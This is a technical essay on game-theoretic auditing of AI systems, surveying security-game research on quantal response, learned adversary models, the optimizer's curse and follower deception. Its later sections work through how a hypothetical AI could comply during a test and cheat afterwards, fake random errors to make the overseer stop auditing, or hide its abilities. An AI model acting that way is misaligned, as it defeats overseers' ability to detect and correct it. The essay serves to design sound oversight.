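Pita and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, without tuning it. They see it as an advantage that one β works for every payoff table, whereas λ has to be estimated again for each. This seems right for their games, where both sides had comparable amounts at stake. But β depends on the units of both sides' payoffs, because it converts the follower's payoffs into the leader's. In the audit game, β = 1 would lead the overseer to audit every job with a target of only 3, because the overseer has far more at stake than the AI.

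Pita and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than the earlier ones, with 363 people playing 8,823 games in 104 settings. The game again had eight gates and three guards. Four settings came from earlier work, and MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in two of them and about equally well in the other two. For the remaining 100, they generated 1,000 payoff tables and picked a sample ranging from tables where the two methods give nearly the same schedule to tables where the schedules differ widely. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of these settings and BRQR in 6, while 52 showed no significant difference.

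The quantal model's predictions were poor. In 83 of the 100 new settings, a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the players' choices came from the predicted distribution. Even in the other 17 settings, BRQR beat MATCH in only three.

A bad estimate of λ could have explained this, so Pita and colleagues took 15 settings that MATCH had won, fitted λ separately to each, and ran them again with 41 new players. The fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won eight of the 15 and tied the rest, and the test rejected the quantal prediction in all 15. The rerun shows that a better λ doesn't always fix the model, but it can't show how a well-fitted λ would do in general, because it only used settings that MATCH had already won.

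### A better account of what attackers respond to

Yang and colleagues had already found that, in two payoff tables, more than 10% of players attacked the least guarded target even though its expected value was poor. When the defender added guards there, no one attacked it. People seemed to react directly to the guards instead of calculating an expected value.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, built this into a model they called SUQR (subjective utility quantal response). It keeps the quantal formula but replaces a target's expected value with a weighted sum:

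w₁ × (probability of a guard) + w₂ × (attacker's reward) + w₃ × (attacker's penalty).

Fitting SUQR's weights to 33 people's choices in ten games gave −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. An attacker maximizing expected value would care more about a higher chance of a guard where it had more at stake. In the fitted formula, ten percentage points of extra coverage at any target cut the odds of an attack there by about 63%, regardless of the stakes. That isn't a rational way to choose, but it described people better. On 100 other payoff tables, the players' choices were statistically compatible with SUQR's predictions in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for the ordinary quantal prediction. Adding the defender's own rewards and penalties to SUQR's sum lowered its figure to 44%.

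SU-BRQR, the algorithm that plans against SUQR, then reversed the earlier result, significantly beating MATCH in 13 of 22 settings and losing in one. The full series of experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The table below compares its main results with those of the MATCH study.

| Comparison | Settings | First method better | No significant difference | Second method better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
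| MATCH against BRQR, new settings | 100 | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| MATCH against BRQR with λ fitted again | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| SU-BRQR against MATCH | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SU-BRQR against MATCH with subjective utility and a tuned β | 22 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR against MATCH, intelligence experts | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR against MATCH, 24 targets, old weights | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR against MATCH, 24 targets, new weights | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

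The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77 in the same games. This was still far from perfect rationality, and SU-BRQR did better than DOBSS in all 22 settings, significantly so in 19. Its lead over MATCH was much smaller than with the online workers, whose choices the weights were fitted to.

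Nguyen and colleagues are right that modelling the adversary is worthwhile, but their own comparisons suggest a narrower lesson. Robust optimization did better than a bad behavioural model but worse than a good one. Most of SU-BRQR's lead over MATCH disappeared when they gave MATCH the same subjective utility and used SUQR to choose its β. The right account of what attackers respond to mattered most, and either method could use it.

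The good model's advantage also depended on having data from the right people and the right game. It shrank with the experts, and again when the game grew to 24 targets and nine guards. Refitting the weights to 388 choices from the larger game restored most of it. A defender without such data has good reason to use MATCH, and an overseer with a newly trained AI system is usually in that position.

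Nguyen and colleagues chose the 22 settings so that the competing methods would recommend clearly different schedules. This choice makes differences between the methods easier to detect but probably overstates how often they matter.

### Quantal commitments as insurance

A leader might plan for a quantal follower without believing that the follower behaves that way. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) proposes using quantal response to guard against errors in the leader's model. In the paper's game, a defender places a decoy at random in a computer network, and an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses a machine to attack. The payoffs come from published severity scores for real software vulnerabilities.

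Their central theorem compares the value a leader assumes with the value she realizes. Let T be the set of follower actions that tie for best under the standard optimal rule, and let D_t be the leader's payoff from each action t in T. In the standard solution, the leader receives the largest D_t. A quantal follower chooses all tied actions equally often, at any λ. As λ grows, the probability that it chooses an action outside T approaches zero, and the leader's payoff approaches the average of the D_t. In this limit, the standard solution overstates the rule's value by the difference between the largest payoff and the average. In the audit game, the assumed value is 9 and the average is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5.

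Rahman and colleagues point out that a slight shift in the leader's rule, the usual way to break the tie, isn't enough against a quantal follower. The margin has to be on the order of 1/λ before the follower clearly favours the wanted action. In the audit game, the AI's margin at the best rates is about 0.26 for λ = 20, 0.74 for λ = 5 and 1.82 for λ = 1.

They also prove that the payoff from the best quantal commitment approaches the standard payoff as λ grows, if the leader can get arbitrarily close to the standard payoff with rules that make the follower's response strictly best. The audit game without a penalty fails this condition because complying is never better than the shortcut and only ties with it at p = 1. For any λ above about 1.3, the overseer's best choice is to audit every job, and it gets 3 instead of the 6 in the standard solution.

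Rahman and colleagues tested how the quantal commitment performs when the assumed λ is wrong. They computed commitments for six assumed values of λ between 0.5 and 50 and simulated each against attackers with the same six true values. Repeating this in four versions of the network gave 144 scenarios, and the quantal commitment beat the standard one in all of them. In the main game, with 16 machines, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.49 points, less than 1% of the standard commitment's payoff of about −77.4.

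The gains of 46% to 175% in the study's abstract come from a separate test, in which Rahman and colleagues varied the costs and rewards across 25 configurations and compared average payoffs. The quantal commitment won every time in that test too. But the test includes the main game's settings for the value of a capture and the cost of an escape, and it rescales the payoffs for each configuration. The percentages therefore probably depend a good deal on the scaling, and they are a poor guide to what a defender would gain in practice. Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest and put more weight on how consistently the quantal commitment won.

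Ties explain nearly all of the gain. In the main game, both methods protect the same five machines (three copies of one server and two of a gateway) with almost the same probabilities. The standard rule leaves all five equally attractive to the attacker and assumes that he picks the one that is best for the defender. A quantal attacker instead splits his attacks evenly among them, but the defender's payoffs from the five differ by only 1.3 points, so the loss is small. In another version of the network, the defender's payoffs from the tied machines ranged from about −63 to −92, and the standard rule earned about −80 instead of the predicted −63.

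Planning for mistakes also helped against attackers who didn't follow the quantal response model. A single commitment planned for λ = 2 beat the standard solution against 12 of 18 simulated attackers. These included attackers with a different pattern of random error and attackers who accepted any nearly optimal target, even when they chose the one that was worst for the defender. The commitment did worse than the standard solution against four attackers, by at most 0.24 points. All four concentrated on a single best target, as the standard solution assumes.

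A leader who is unsure of λ can average over several values or plan for the worst of them. The two approaches gave almost identical results in the network game but would differ in the audit game. Of the rates in the table above, 0.43 has the highest average payoff over λ = 1, 5 and 20, while 0.71 has the highest worst-case payoff.

The worst follower for the leader can be one of intermediate accuracy. In the eight-machine version of the network, the defender's best achievable payoff was lowest at about λ = 0.5. In the audit game, the overseer's best achievable payoff is lowest at λ = 2/9, where it is 4.5. An AI that chose completely at random would be slightly better for the overseer, which could stop auditing and collect 10 on half the jobs.

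### Whether an AI system's deviations are mistakes

Rahman and colleagues note that quantal response has long had support as a rough description of human choice. There is less evidence that it describes language models. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested language models on rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma under the same conditions as human subjects and found only a partial form of human-like bounded rationality. An overseer therefore shouldn't use a value of λ taken from human experiments.

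Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to measure λ for seven language models. In one of their games, each player gets a secret number, claims that number or a higher one, and decides whether to challenge the other player's claim. The data were good enough to fit λ for five of the models, with values between 0.53 and 1.11. However, assuming that each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any quantal or equilibrium model they tried.

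If that finding carried over to the audit game, audits would not deter the AI. If the AI took the shortcut on 30% of jobs at every audit rate p, the overseer's payoff would be 0.7 × (10 − 4p), which is 6.3 at p = 0.25 and 7 with no audits. Since no audit rate would change the AI's behaviour, the overseer would have to change the AI itself.

The evidence for such fixed rates is limited. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ with a simplified payoff formula that didn't match the game the models played, which may account for some of the quantal model's poor performance. The systems they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also much weaker than the best available in late 2026. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game in plainer terms, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to about two thirds, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. An overseer who fitted λ to one phrasing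 of a task could therefore badly mispredict the AI's behavior under another.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran AI models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the total error into bias (the same wrong result every time) and variance (inconsistency between runs). In all the frontier models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions, but less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones.

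Variance is the kind of error that quantal response describes. If an AI's choices between complying and cheating follow the same pattern, λ would be lower on long, difficult jobs, which would need more audits. An overseer might audit 43% of the easy jobs and 71% of the hard ones. This assumption is very uncertain, because Hägele and colleagues measured errors against the right answer to a task. A model that often gets hard problems wrong in different ways may still be consistent about whether it cheats.

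The methods in this section all come from settings where the leader calculates better than the follower. The defender has software and the attacker is a person making a quick decision, so it is reasonable to treat a departure from the predicted response as the attacker's mistake. If an AI system is more capable than its overseer, an unexpected choice may be correct given the system's aims, and the overseer's payoff table may be wrong.

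Suppose the overseer audits 43% of jobs and finds a shortcut on about one job in 40. The AI could be quantal with λ = 5, or it could be an AI that never errs but for which the shortcut is worth 5 instead of 1 on one job in 40, perhaps because the honest solution is very long. On those jobs, the second AI gains 0.57 × 5 − 0.43 × 3 = 1.56 on average by cheating, so it cheats every time. Raising the audit rate would help distinguish the two. At 50%, the quantal AI would take shortcuts on only about one job in 150, while the other AI would take as many as before until the rate reached 62.5%.

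Quantal response can therefore make an overseer too optimistic about more capable systems. With the payoffs fixed, the overseer's best achievable payoff in the audit game rises from 6.2 at λ = 1 to 8.7 at λ = 20. Greater capability may well raise λ, but it may also help the AI find profitable shortcuts that the overseer has undervalued. MATCH has the advantage that its cap applies to every action in the table, whatever the AI's reason for choosing it. But the cap is loosest for actions that the overseer believes would greatly reduce the AI's payoff. At β = 9, it allows a single shortcut to eliminate the overseer's entire payoff of 8.1.

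The overseer can tell the two explanations apart by giving the AI each of several jobs many times. A quantal AI will occasionally take the shortcut on any job, whereas an AI with a strong reason to cheat will take it on the same few jobs nearly every time. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the quantal AI's shortcuts are mostly variance and the other AI's are mostly bias. The test only works if the AI treats the repeated jobs as ordinary work.

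## Fitting the rule to a learned model of behaviour

An overseer with records of past behaviour can fit a model to them and choose the rule with the highest predicted utility. The fitted parameters could be a compliance threshold, a value of λ or a set of SUQR weights. Because the overseer compares many rules, it tends to choose one whose utility the model overestimates, so the model's errors don't average out.

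### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an overseer compares ten rules that are each truly worth 8. Its estimate of each rule is right on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 1. If the overseer picks the rule with the highest estimate, it will expect a value of about 9.5 on average but get 8. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

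V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The left-hand step holds because μ_j is at least μ_i, and the right-hand step because V_i is at least V_j. The last term averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the overestimate of the chosen option averages zero or more.

The average overestimate grows with the number of options. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is 0.56 standard errors for two options and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the simulation and gives new figures for three options. When the true values are one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first published, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the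 time. The overestimate falls to 0.07 only when the values are three standard errors apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. If the prior for a rule's value is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate V has standard error e, the corrected value is

m + (V − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

The overseer then ranks the rules by their corrected values. With m = 8 and s = 0.5, the winning estimate of 9.54 shrinks to 8.31.

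The correction removes the bias only if the true values are distributed as the prior says. With m = 9, the same estimate shrinks to 9.11, which is still 1.11 too high. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker often has no good source for these distributions. The overseer can partly address this by estimating the prior from the options themselves, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. If the ten estimates vary about as much as noise alone would cause, the rules probably differ very little, and the overseer should shrink all ten estimates most of the way to their average. This could shrink the estimate for one exceptional rule too far. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which deals with online experiments, gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor for this reason.

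If all the estimates are equally precise and share one prior, the correction lowers the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. If precision varies, it can also change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes labelled with the number of coins inside. One label reads 50 and is exact, while the other nine can be wrong by nearly 20 in either direction. Those nine boxes all contain 45 coins, but the highest label among them reads 60, so choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50. An overseer faces the same kind of choice between a rule it has used for months and a new rule supported only by the model's forecast.

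### Why the curse is worse for a commitment

With ten equally good rules, the curse makes the forecast wrong but doesn't affect the outcome, because the overseer gets 8 whichever rule it picks. When a commitment is based on a learned model, the outcome can suffer too, and the commitment can lose most of its value. This is because the optimal audit rate is right at the compliance threshold, where the model only just predicts compliance and a small error changes the AI's response.

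Suppose the true threshold is 0.25, the AI best-responds, and the overseer's estimate of the threshold is right on average with a standard error of 0.05. If the overseer commits to a rate equal to its estimate, the rate is too low half the time, and the overseer gets 0. The other half of the time, the rate is too high by 0.04 on average, and the overseer gets about 8.84. Its average payoff is therefore about 4.4, although the model predicts 9 on average.

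Now let the overseer add a margin m to its estimate. With standard error e, its average payoff is

(9 − 4m) × Φ(m/e) − 4e × φ(m/e),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value and φ is its density. For e = 0.05, the best margin is about 0.12, which raises the average payoff to about 8.4. The overseer then audits 37% of jobs on average, and there is less than a 1% chance that its rate is too low.

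| Standard error of the threshold | Average payoff at the estimate | Best margin | Average payoff with that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.3 | 0.21 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.03 | 8.9 |

More data hardly helps an overseer who commits at the estimate. Cutting the standard error from 0.10 to 0.01 usually takes a hundred times as much data, but it raises the average payoff only from 4.3 to 4.5, because the estimate is still too low half the time. If the overseer adds a margin, the same increase in data raises the payoff from 8.0 to 8.9. The overseer can also use the table to choose δ from data. Each percentage point of audit rate is worth 0.04 to the AI, so a margin of 0.12, or 12 percentage points, corresponds to a δ of 0.48.

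Smith and Winkler's correction gives almost the same margin. If the overseer starts with a flat prior over thresholds, an estimate of 0.25 means the threshold is probably within about 0.05 of that. Given that uncertainty, the audit rate with the highest average payoff is about 0.37. A bad prior would undo much of the benefit. An overseer who initially expected a threshold of 0.10, give or take 0.05, would choose a rate of about 0.265 on average and earn about 6.5.

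Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable payoff and choosing the option that tolerates the largest error while still achieving it, which requires no prior. An overseer who needs a payoff of 8.5 per job can audit up to 37.5% of jobs. If it estimates the threshold at 0.25, that rate tolerates an underestimate of up to 0.125. The overseer has to decide what payoff it needs instead of how likely each error is, which may be easier for someone with a fixed budget.

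Errors that all the estimates share usually weaken the curse. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, for example, the ranking is still right. A learned follower model can lack this protection even though one set of parameters generates its predictions for every rule. In the audit game, underestimating the threshold is enough to cause the whole loss. The predictions are still correct for most audit rates, but they are badly wrong for rates just below the true threshold, and the overseer chooses one of those.

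### How much data a follower model needs

A quantal follower, which sometimes makes mistakes, is easier to learn about than an exact best responder, because how often it chooses each action reveals how it values that action. An exact best responder reveals only its favourite action under each rule. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) uses this to show that a defender can learn an attacker's utilities from his responses to only three patrol schedules.

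The method assumes that the attacker's utility for each target changes linearly with the probability of a guard there. The logarithm of the ratio of attacks on two targets equals the difference between their utilities, so each schedule yields one fewer equation than there are targets. With eight targets, there are 15 unknowns and each schedule gives seven equations. Two schedules therefore give one equation too few, and three give more than enough.

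The number of attacks needed under each schedule to learn the attacker's utilities to within ε grows with the square of 1/(ενλ′), where ν and λ′ measure how much the three schedules differ. The number also grows as the least common attack becomes rarer. If the defender's payoffs run from −1 to 1 and ε is at most 1/4, the schedule that looks best under the learned model gives the defender a payoff within 8ε of the true best. An error of 0.05 could therefore lower the defender's payoff by up to 0.4, a fifth of the range. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, 2,000 attacks per schedule were enough to predict each target's share of attacks to within about two percentage points.

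An overseer can estimate a quantal AI's response from only two audit rates, because the log-odds of compliance are linear in the audit rate p. For λ = 5, the log-odds are 20p − 5, which is zero at the threshold of 0.25. If the overseer watches 400 jobs at each of the rates 0.30 and 0.31, its estimate of the slope has a standard error of about 16, so the true slope of 20 is barely distinguishable from zero. With the same number of jobs at 0.30 and 0.40, the standard error is about 2.6. Rates of 0.20 and 0.30 would reduce it to 1.6, but the AI would take the shortcut on nearly three quarters of the jobs at the lower rate.

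Haghtalab and colleagues found the same pattern in data from human players. For each payoff table, they fitted one model to the three most different schedules and another to the three most similar ones. The first model predicted attacks better in 19 of 22 tables in one data set and in 7 of 8 in another, although the samples were too small for statistical tests.

The amount of data needed also depends on how flexible the model is. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) gives bounds on how many observed attacks are enough to learn, with high probability, a model nearly as accurate as the best one of its kind. For a general form of SUQR with T targets, the number grows roughly as T log T. For a model that assumes only that behaviour changes gradually with the rule, the bound contains the factor T^(T+1), which is about 134 million for eight targets.

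Such bounds describe the worst case, and flexible models can do well on far less data. Sinha and colleagues found that the flexible model predicted attacks better than SUQR on records of 655 poaching attacks in a Ugandan national park, but SUQR did better on laboratory data with about 40 attacks for each of 16 schedules. An overseer that can run thousands of jobs has more data to learn from than park rangers do, at least until the developer retrains the AI and the old data no longer applies.

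### Accurate predictions and bad rules

Sinha and colleagues also explain how a model can predict well and still lead to a bad rule. Researchers normally measure accuracy on the rules the leader has used, but the leader then optimizes over all possible rules. Suppose an overseer has always audited half of all jobs and has never found a shortcut. A model in which the AI complies at every audit rate fits this record perfectly. An overseer who optimizes using this model will stop auditing, expecting a payoff of 10, and will get 0.

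To guarantee a nearly optimal payoff, Sinha and colleagues require data from past rules near both the true optimum and the rule the leader chooses. Nobody knows the true optimum in advance, so in practice the leader needs data from all the rules that might be good. They also assume that the follower's response changes gradually with the rule, which is not true of an exact best responder.

In *Beware the Soothsayer* (2015), Ford, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often models that predict behaviour better also produce better guard schedules. In their experiment, 394 people each chose routes through 15 small networks to reach a reward without meeting a guard. For each network and test set, Ford and colleagues compared several behavioural models by their prediction error and by the performance of the guard schedules based on them. Lower error was strongly associated with better performance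 in only 22% to 24% of these comparisons, compared with 91% in earlier security games without networks.

The contrast between the two figures is probably overstated. The earlier games compared only two models, so 91% means that the more accurate one usually gave the better schedule, and chance alone would give 50%. In the network games, the test required a correlation stronger than −0.7 across several models, which is much harder to meet by chance. Even so, 22% to 24% is too low for a defender to choose a model on accuracy alone.

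A shortage of training data doesn't seem to explain the poor result, because most models' errors had levelled off by 33 observations, the number used. The variety of the data may matter more. Ford and colleagues trained some models on responses to a cautious maximin schedule, which gave players 50 distinguishable options across the 15 networks, and others on responses to a more varied schedule, which gave them 86. Training on the second set, which was about the same size, doubled the share of strong correlations. This suggests that varied rules help, but there were only two training sets, and they differed in other ways too.

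### Training the model on the leader's payoff

Another solution is to change the model's training objective. A standard method first fits the follower model for accuracy and then optimizes the rule against it. In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) instead train the model to raise the payoff of the resulting rule, an approach called decision-focused learning.

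A game with three targets and one guard shows why fitting an accurate model of the attacker differs from fitting one that gives a good schedule. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the defender cares about all three equally. The best schedule guards each of the first two half the time. A model with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives exactly this schedule, although it treats the third target as worthless. A model with a slightly too high value for the third target gives a worse schedule, although its error is much smaller.

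To train on payoffs, Perrault and colleagues need to know two things at each step:

- They calculate how the best schedule would shift if the model's predictions changed slightly, using a simple approximation of the optimization problem around its current solution.
- They estimate how attackers would have responded to that new schedule, which nobody has ever used. In SUQR, the effect of guards is separate from the appeal of the target, so they can estimate the appeal from past attacks and substitute the new guard probabilities.

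Perrault and colleagues tested their method on Nguyen and colleagues' data from human players. With eight targets, it improved the defender's results by up to 33%. With 24 targets, the improvement reached 66% when they varied the number of attacks in the training data. The method's predictions were nevertheless 2% to 20% worse by a standard measure of error. Both improvements come from favourable cases, and the percentages seem to be relative to the standard method's gain over a crude baseline, so they look largest where that gain was small. In simulations, the standard method caught up as the data grew. The simulations also gave every method the true effect of guards on attackers, which a real defender could learn only by varying the schedule.

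In the audit game, training a model for accuracy penalises a threshold estimate equally for being 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The first error lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 9. A model trained on the overseer's payoff would overstate the threshold, placing it near 0.37 when the estimate from the data is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05. The overseer would not need to add a safety margin separately, but the figure would no longer be an unbiased estimate of what the AI will do, and the overseer would have to retrain the model if its own payoffs changed.

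Perrault and colleagues found no evidence that their method did better by allowing for uncertainty in this way. In their simulations, its advantage was larger where the standard model was already accurate, and the method's errors were smaller on the targets that mattered most to the defender. Their simulated attackers followed a quantal response model, though, so a small error never caused the sudden loss it causes in the audit game.

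### A working procedure

If the AI hasn't shaped its record on purpose, these results suggest four steps for an overseer:

1. **Vary the rule while collecting data.** The overseer could assign batches of jobs at random to audit rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and tell the AI which rate applies. All three are above the estimated threshold, so the data is fairly cheap to collect.
2. **Penalize rules far from those already tried.** Suppose the fitted model predicts compliance down to a rate of 0.15. Moving there from 0.30 appears to raise the payoff from 8.8 to 9.4, or 4 for each unit of audit rate. Any penalty steeper than 4 per unit of distance from the nearest rate tried keeps the overseer at 0.30 or above. If it wants to go lower, it can test a slightly lower rate on a few jobs where a shortcut would do little damage.
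3. **Judge the chosen rule on data that played no part in choosing it.** *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) connects the optimizer's curse to the standard practice in machine learning of testing a model on data held back from training. If the overseer retested the winner of the ten equal rules, the new estimate would average 8. Held-back records can only judge rates close to those in the data, so a new rate needs a fresh trial. If the rule fails and the overseer picks another, it needs fresh data again, because choosing among trial results brings the curse back.
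4. **Report the corrected value.** Suppose the overseer settles on a rate of 0.37, audits every job in a trial of 100 while the AI still expects a rate of 0.37, and finds no shortcuts. The true share of shortcuts could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. The overseer should therefore report a payoff of between 8.3 and 8.5 per job, not the 9 that the model predicts for auditing exactly at the estimated threshold.

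## Planning for a follower that misrepresents its type

A follower that knows its record will determine the rule has a reason to shape that record on purpose.

Suppose the overseer tests each new system on 100 jobs, auditing 30% of them, before it commits to a rate. A tempted AI, which gains 3 from an undetected shortcut, would gain an average of 3 − 6 × 0.30 = 1.2 per shortcut at this rate. If it takes shortcuts during the test, the overseer recognizes it and audits half of all later jobs, so it gains nothing on average from further shortcuts. If it complies throughout the test, the overseer mistakes it for an ordinary AI and commits to p = 0.25. The tempted AI then takes the shortcut on every job, gaining 1.5 on average, and the overseer gets 0. The AI gives up 120 in total by complying during the test, but recovers this within 80 jobs.

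Protection against honest estimation error doesn't solve this problem. If the overseer adds a margin of 12 percentage points, a shortcut is still worth 0.78 to the tempted AI. A test of 1,000 jobs multiplies the AI's loss from lying by ten, but it also makes the overseer more confident in the wrong estimate, and the AI still gains overall if it goes on to do more than 800 jobs.

### The best lie in a security game

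*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who learns an attacker's payoffs from his responses to various guard schedules, then commits to the best schedule against those payoffs. The paper simplifies the learning to one step, in which the attacker reports a type that may be false. He then keeps acting as that type would, because a sudden change would give him away.

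In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target and nothing otherwise. The attacker gains 3 from hitting A unguarded, 1 from hitting B unguarded and nothing from hitting a guarded target. If he is honest, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Attacking either target then gains him 0.75 on average. He attacks A, and she loses 0.25 on average. If he pretends that hitting A unguarded gains him only 1, she guards each target half the time. He attacks A, which is consistent with his pretence, and gains 1.5 on average, while her average loss doubles to 0.5.

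The false payoffs make the game zero-sum, so the defender plays her maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in any security game of this kind, the attacker can do no better than a lie that leads her to play maximin. She can get at least her maximin payoff whatever type she believes she faces, so she guards the target she expects him to attack well enough to get it. The attacker therefore can't reduce the protection of the target he attacks below that level. A maximin schedule can hold every target at its minimum level at once, which lets him attack the one he truly prefers. The defender could have calculated this schedule without learning anything about him.

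Later work shows that such lies are practical to find. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly so, even when it can choose from infinitely many. The experiments in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) found significant losses for the defender.

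The assumption that the follower keeps behaving like the type it imitates matters a great deal in the audit game. A tempted AI that kept imitating an ordinary one would have to comply at p = 0.25. It would get 0, the same as if it were honest about its type, and the overseer would get 9 instead of 8. If the tempted AI has to keep imitating one type, it does better by choosing the undeterrable AI and taking shortcuts at every audit rate the overseer tries. The overseer would conclude that audits are useless and might well stop them. The tempted AI would then gain 3 on every job, and the overseer would get 0, its maximin value.

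### Committing to a response to each report

The lie in the guard example works because the defender always plays the schedule that is best against the reported type. Suppose she instead reduces the guard on B from 50% to 49% whenever she would have split the guard equally. The type the attacker is imitating now strictly prefers B. To keep imitating that type, he has to attack B, which gives him about 0.5, less than the 0.75 he gets by being honest.

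Gan and colleagues generalize this idea to a policy, which specifies a schedule and an expected response for each type the attacker might report. The defender commits to the whole policy, and the attacker then chooses his report. To score a policy, Gan and colleagues divide the defender's payoff against each type by what she would have got if that type had been honest, and take the lowest ratio. Like minimax regret, this measure doesn't penalize a policy for doing badly against types that no policy could handle well.

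If the attacker's possible types form a finite list, the defender in a security game can quickly compute her best policy, and this policy makes honesty optimal for every type. If the set of types is infinite or unknown, one suggestion is that she add some randomness. When the reported type is indifferent between several targets, she makes small adjustments that steer the attacker to one of them at random, favouring those that are better for her. An honest attacker loses nothing, but a liar can no longer count on getting the target he wants.

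In simulations with random attacker types, ignoring deception made little difference to the defender's payoff. When the possible types always included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, a defender that ignored deception did far worse than one using the best policy, which sometimes came close to the payoff against an honest attacker. The danger from deception therefore depends largely on whether the defender would believe the lie that most helps the attacker.

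*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, by Gan, Xu and colleagues, adds a prior over types. In its example, rangers can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. Against honest poachers, the rangers would average a payoff of 0.25. If they ignore deception, type A imitates type B and they average 0. Under the best policy, when a poacher acts like type B, the rangers patrol area 1 very slightly more than they otherwise would, so that a real type B prefers area 2. A type A poacher would lose by choosing area 2 as well, so he stops imitating type B. The rangers then average 0.2475, only 0.0025 less than against honest poachers.

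Such a policy can always do at least as well as the best single rule for all types, because it can apply that rule to every report, which leaves the follower no reason to lie. However, Gan and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no fast method can come reasonably close to the best policy in every general Stackelberg game. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can also randomize over the schedules for each report and considers only policies that make honesty optimal.

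### Distorting a fitted model of mistakes

A follower can also fake its rate of errors. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) considers a defender who knows the attackers' payoffs and fits a single quantal response parameter, λ, to the pooled attacks of several attackers. Park rangers often have to pool data this way because they can't tell which poacher set which snare. One attacker in the model is fully rational and chooses his attacks during the learning phase to mislead the defender.

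In simulated games with 40 targets, this attacker drove the fitted λ very low. He did much better than he would have by attacking honestly, the defender did much worse, and the effect grew with his share of the attacks. An overseer that pools records from several AI systems could have the same problem even if only one of them behaves strategically.

In the audit game, an ordinary AI could choose at random between complying and taking the shortcut throughout the test, whatever the audit rate, so the overseer would fit a λ close to 0. The best audit rate is 0 for any λ below about 0.18, so the overseer would stop auditing, expect a payoff of about 5 and get 0. Without audits, it couldn't detect that the AI's behaviour had changed.

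### Hidden preferences and hidden abilities

An overseer of an advanced AI system may not know what the system wants or what it can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse this case in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September, with tools that economists use to design auctions and contracts. An agent's type includes its preferences, the actions available to it and the information it can obtain. The designer commits to a mechanism that sets rewards and permissions based on what the agent reports. A report can be a test score, a proposal submitted for approval, an answer in an interview or a record of behaviour on probation.

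Their main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability it has, for example by failing a hard problem on purpose, but can't fake an ability it lacks. This limits which types can imitate which. The agent also acts after reporting its type, so it can combine two deviations by pretending to be another type and then doing something that type wouldn't do. The tempted AI does this when it complies during the test and cheats afterwards, but the consistent attackers in the security games could not.

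Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If the designer can achieve an outcome with some mechanism, she can also achieve it with one in which every type does best by reporting truthfully and then following the recommended action. To prove this, they build into the new mechanism whatever each type would have done under the old one. If a type could now gain by a false report, it could have gained under the old mechanism by copying the other type's messages. The designer can therefore limit her search to mechanisms that make honesty and obedience optimal, although she may achieve little even with the best of these.

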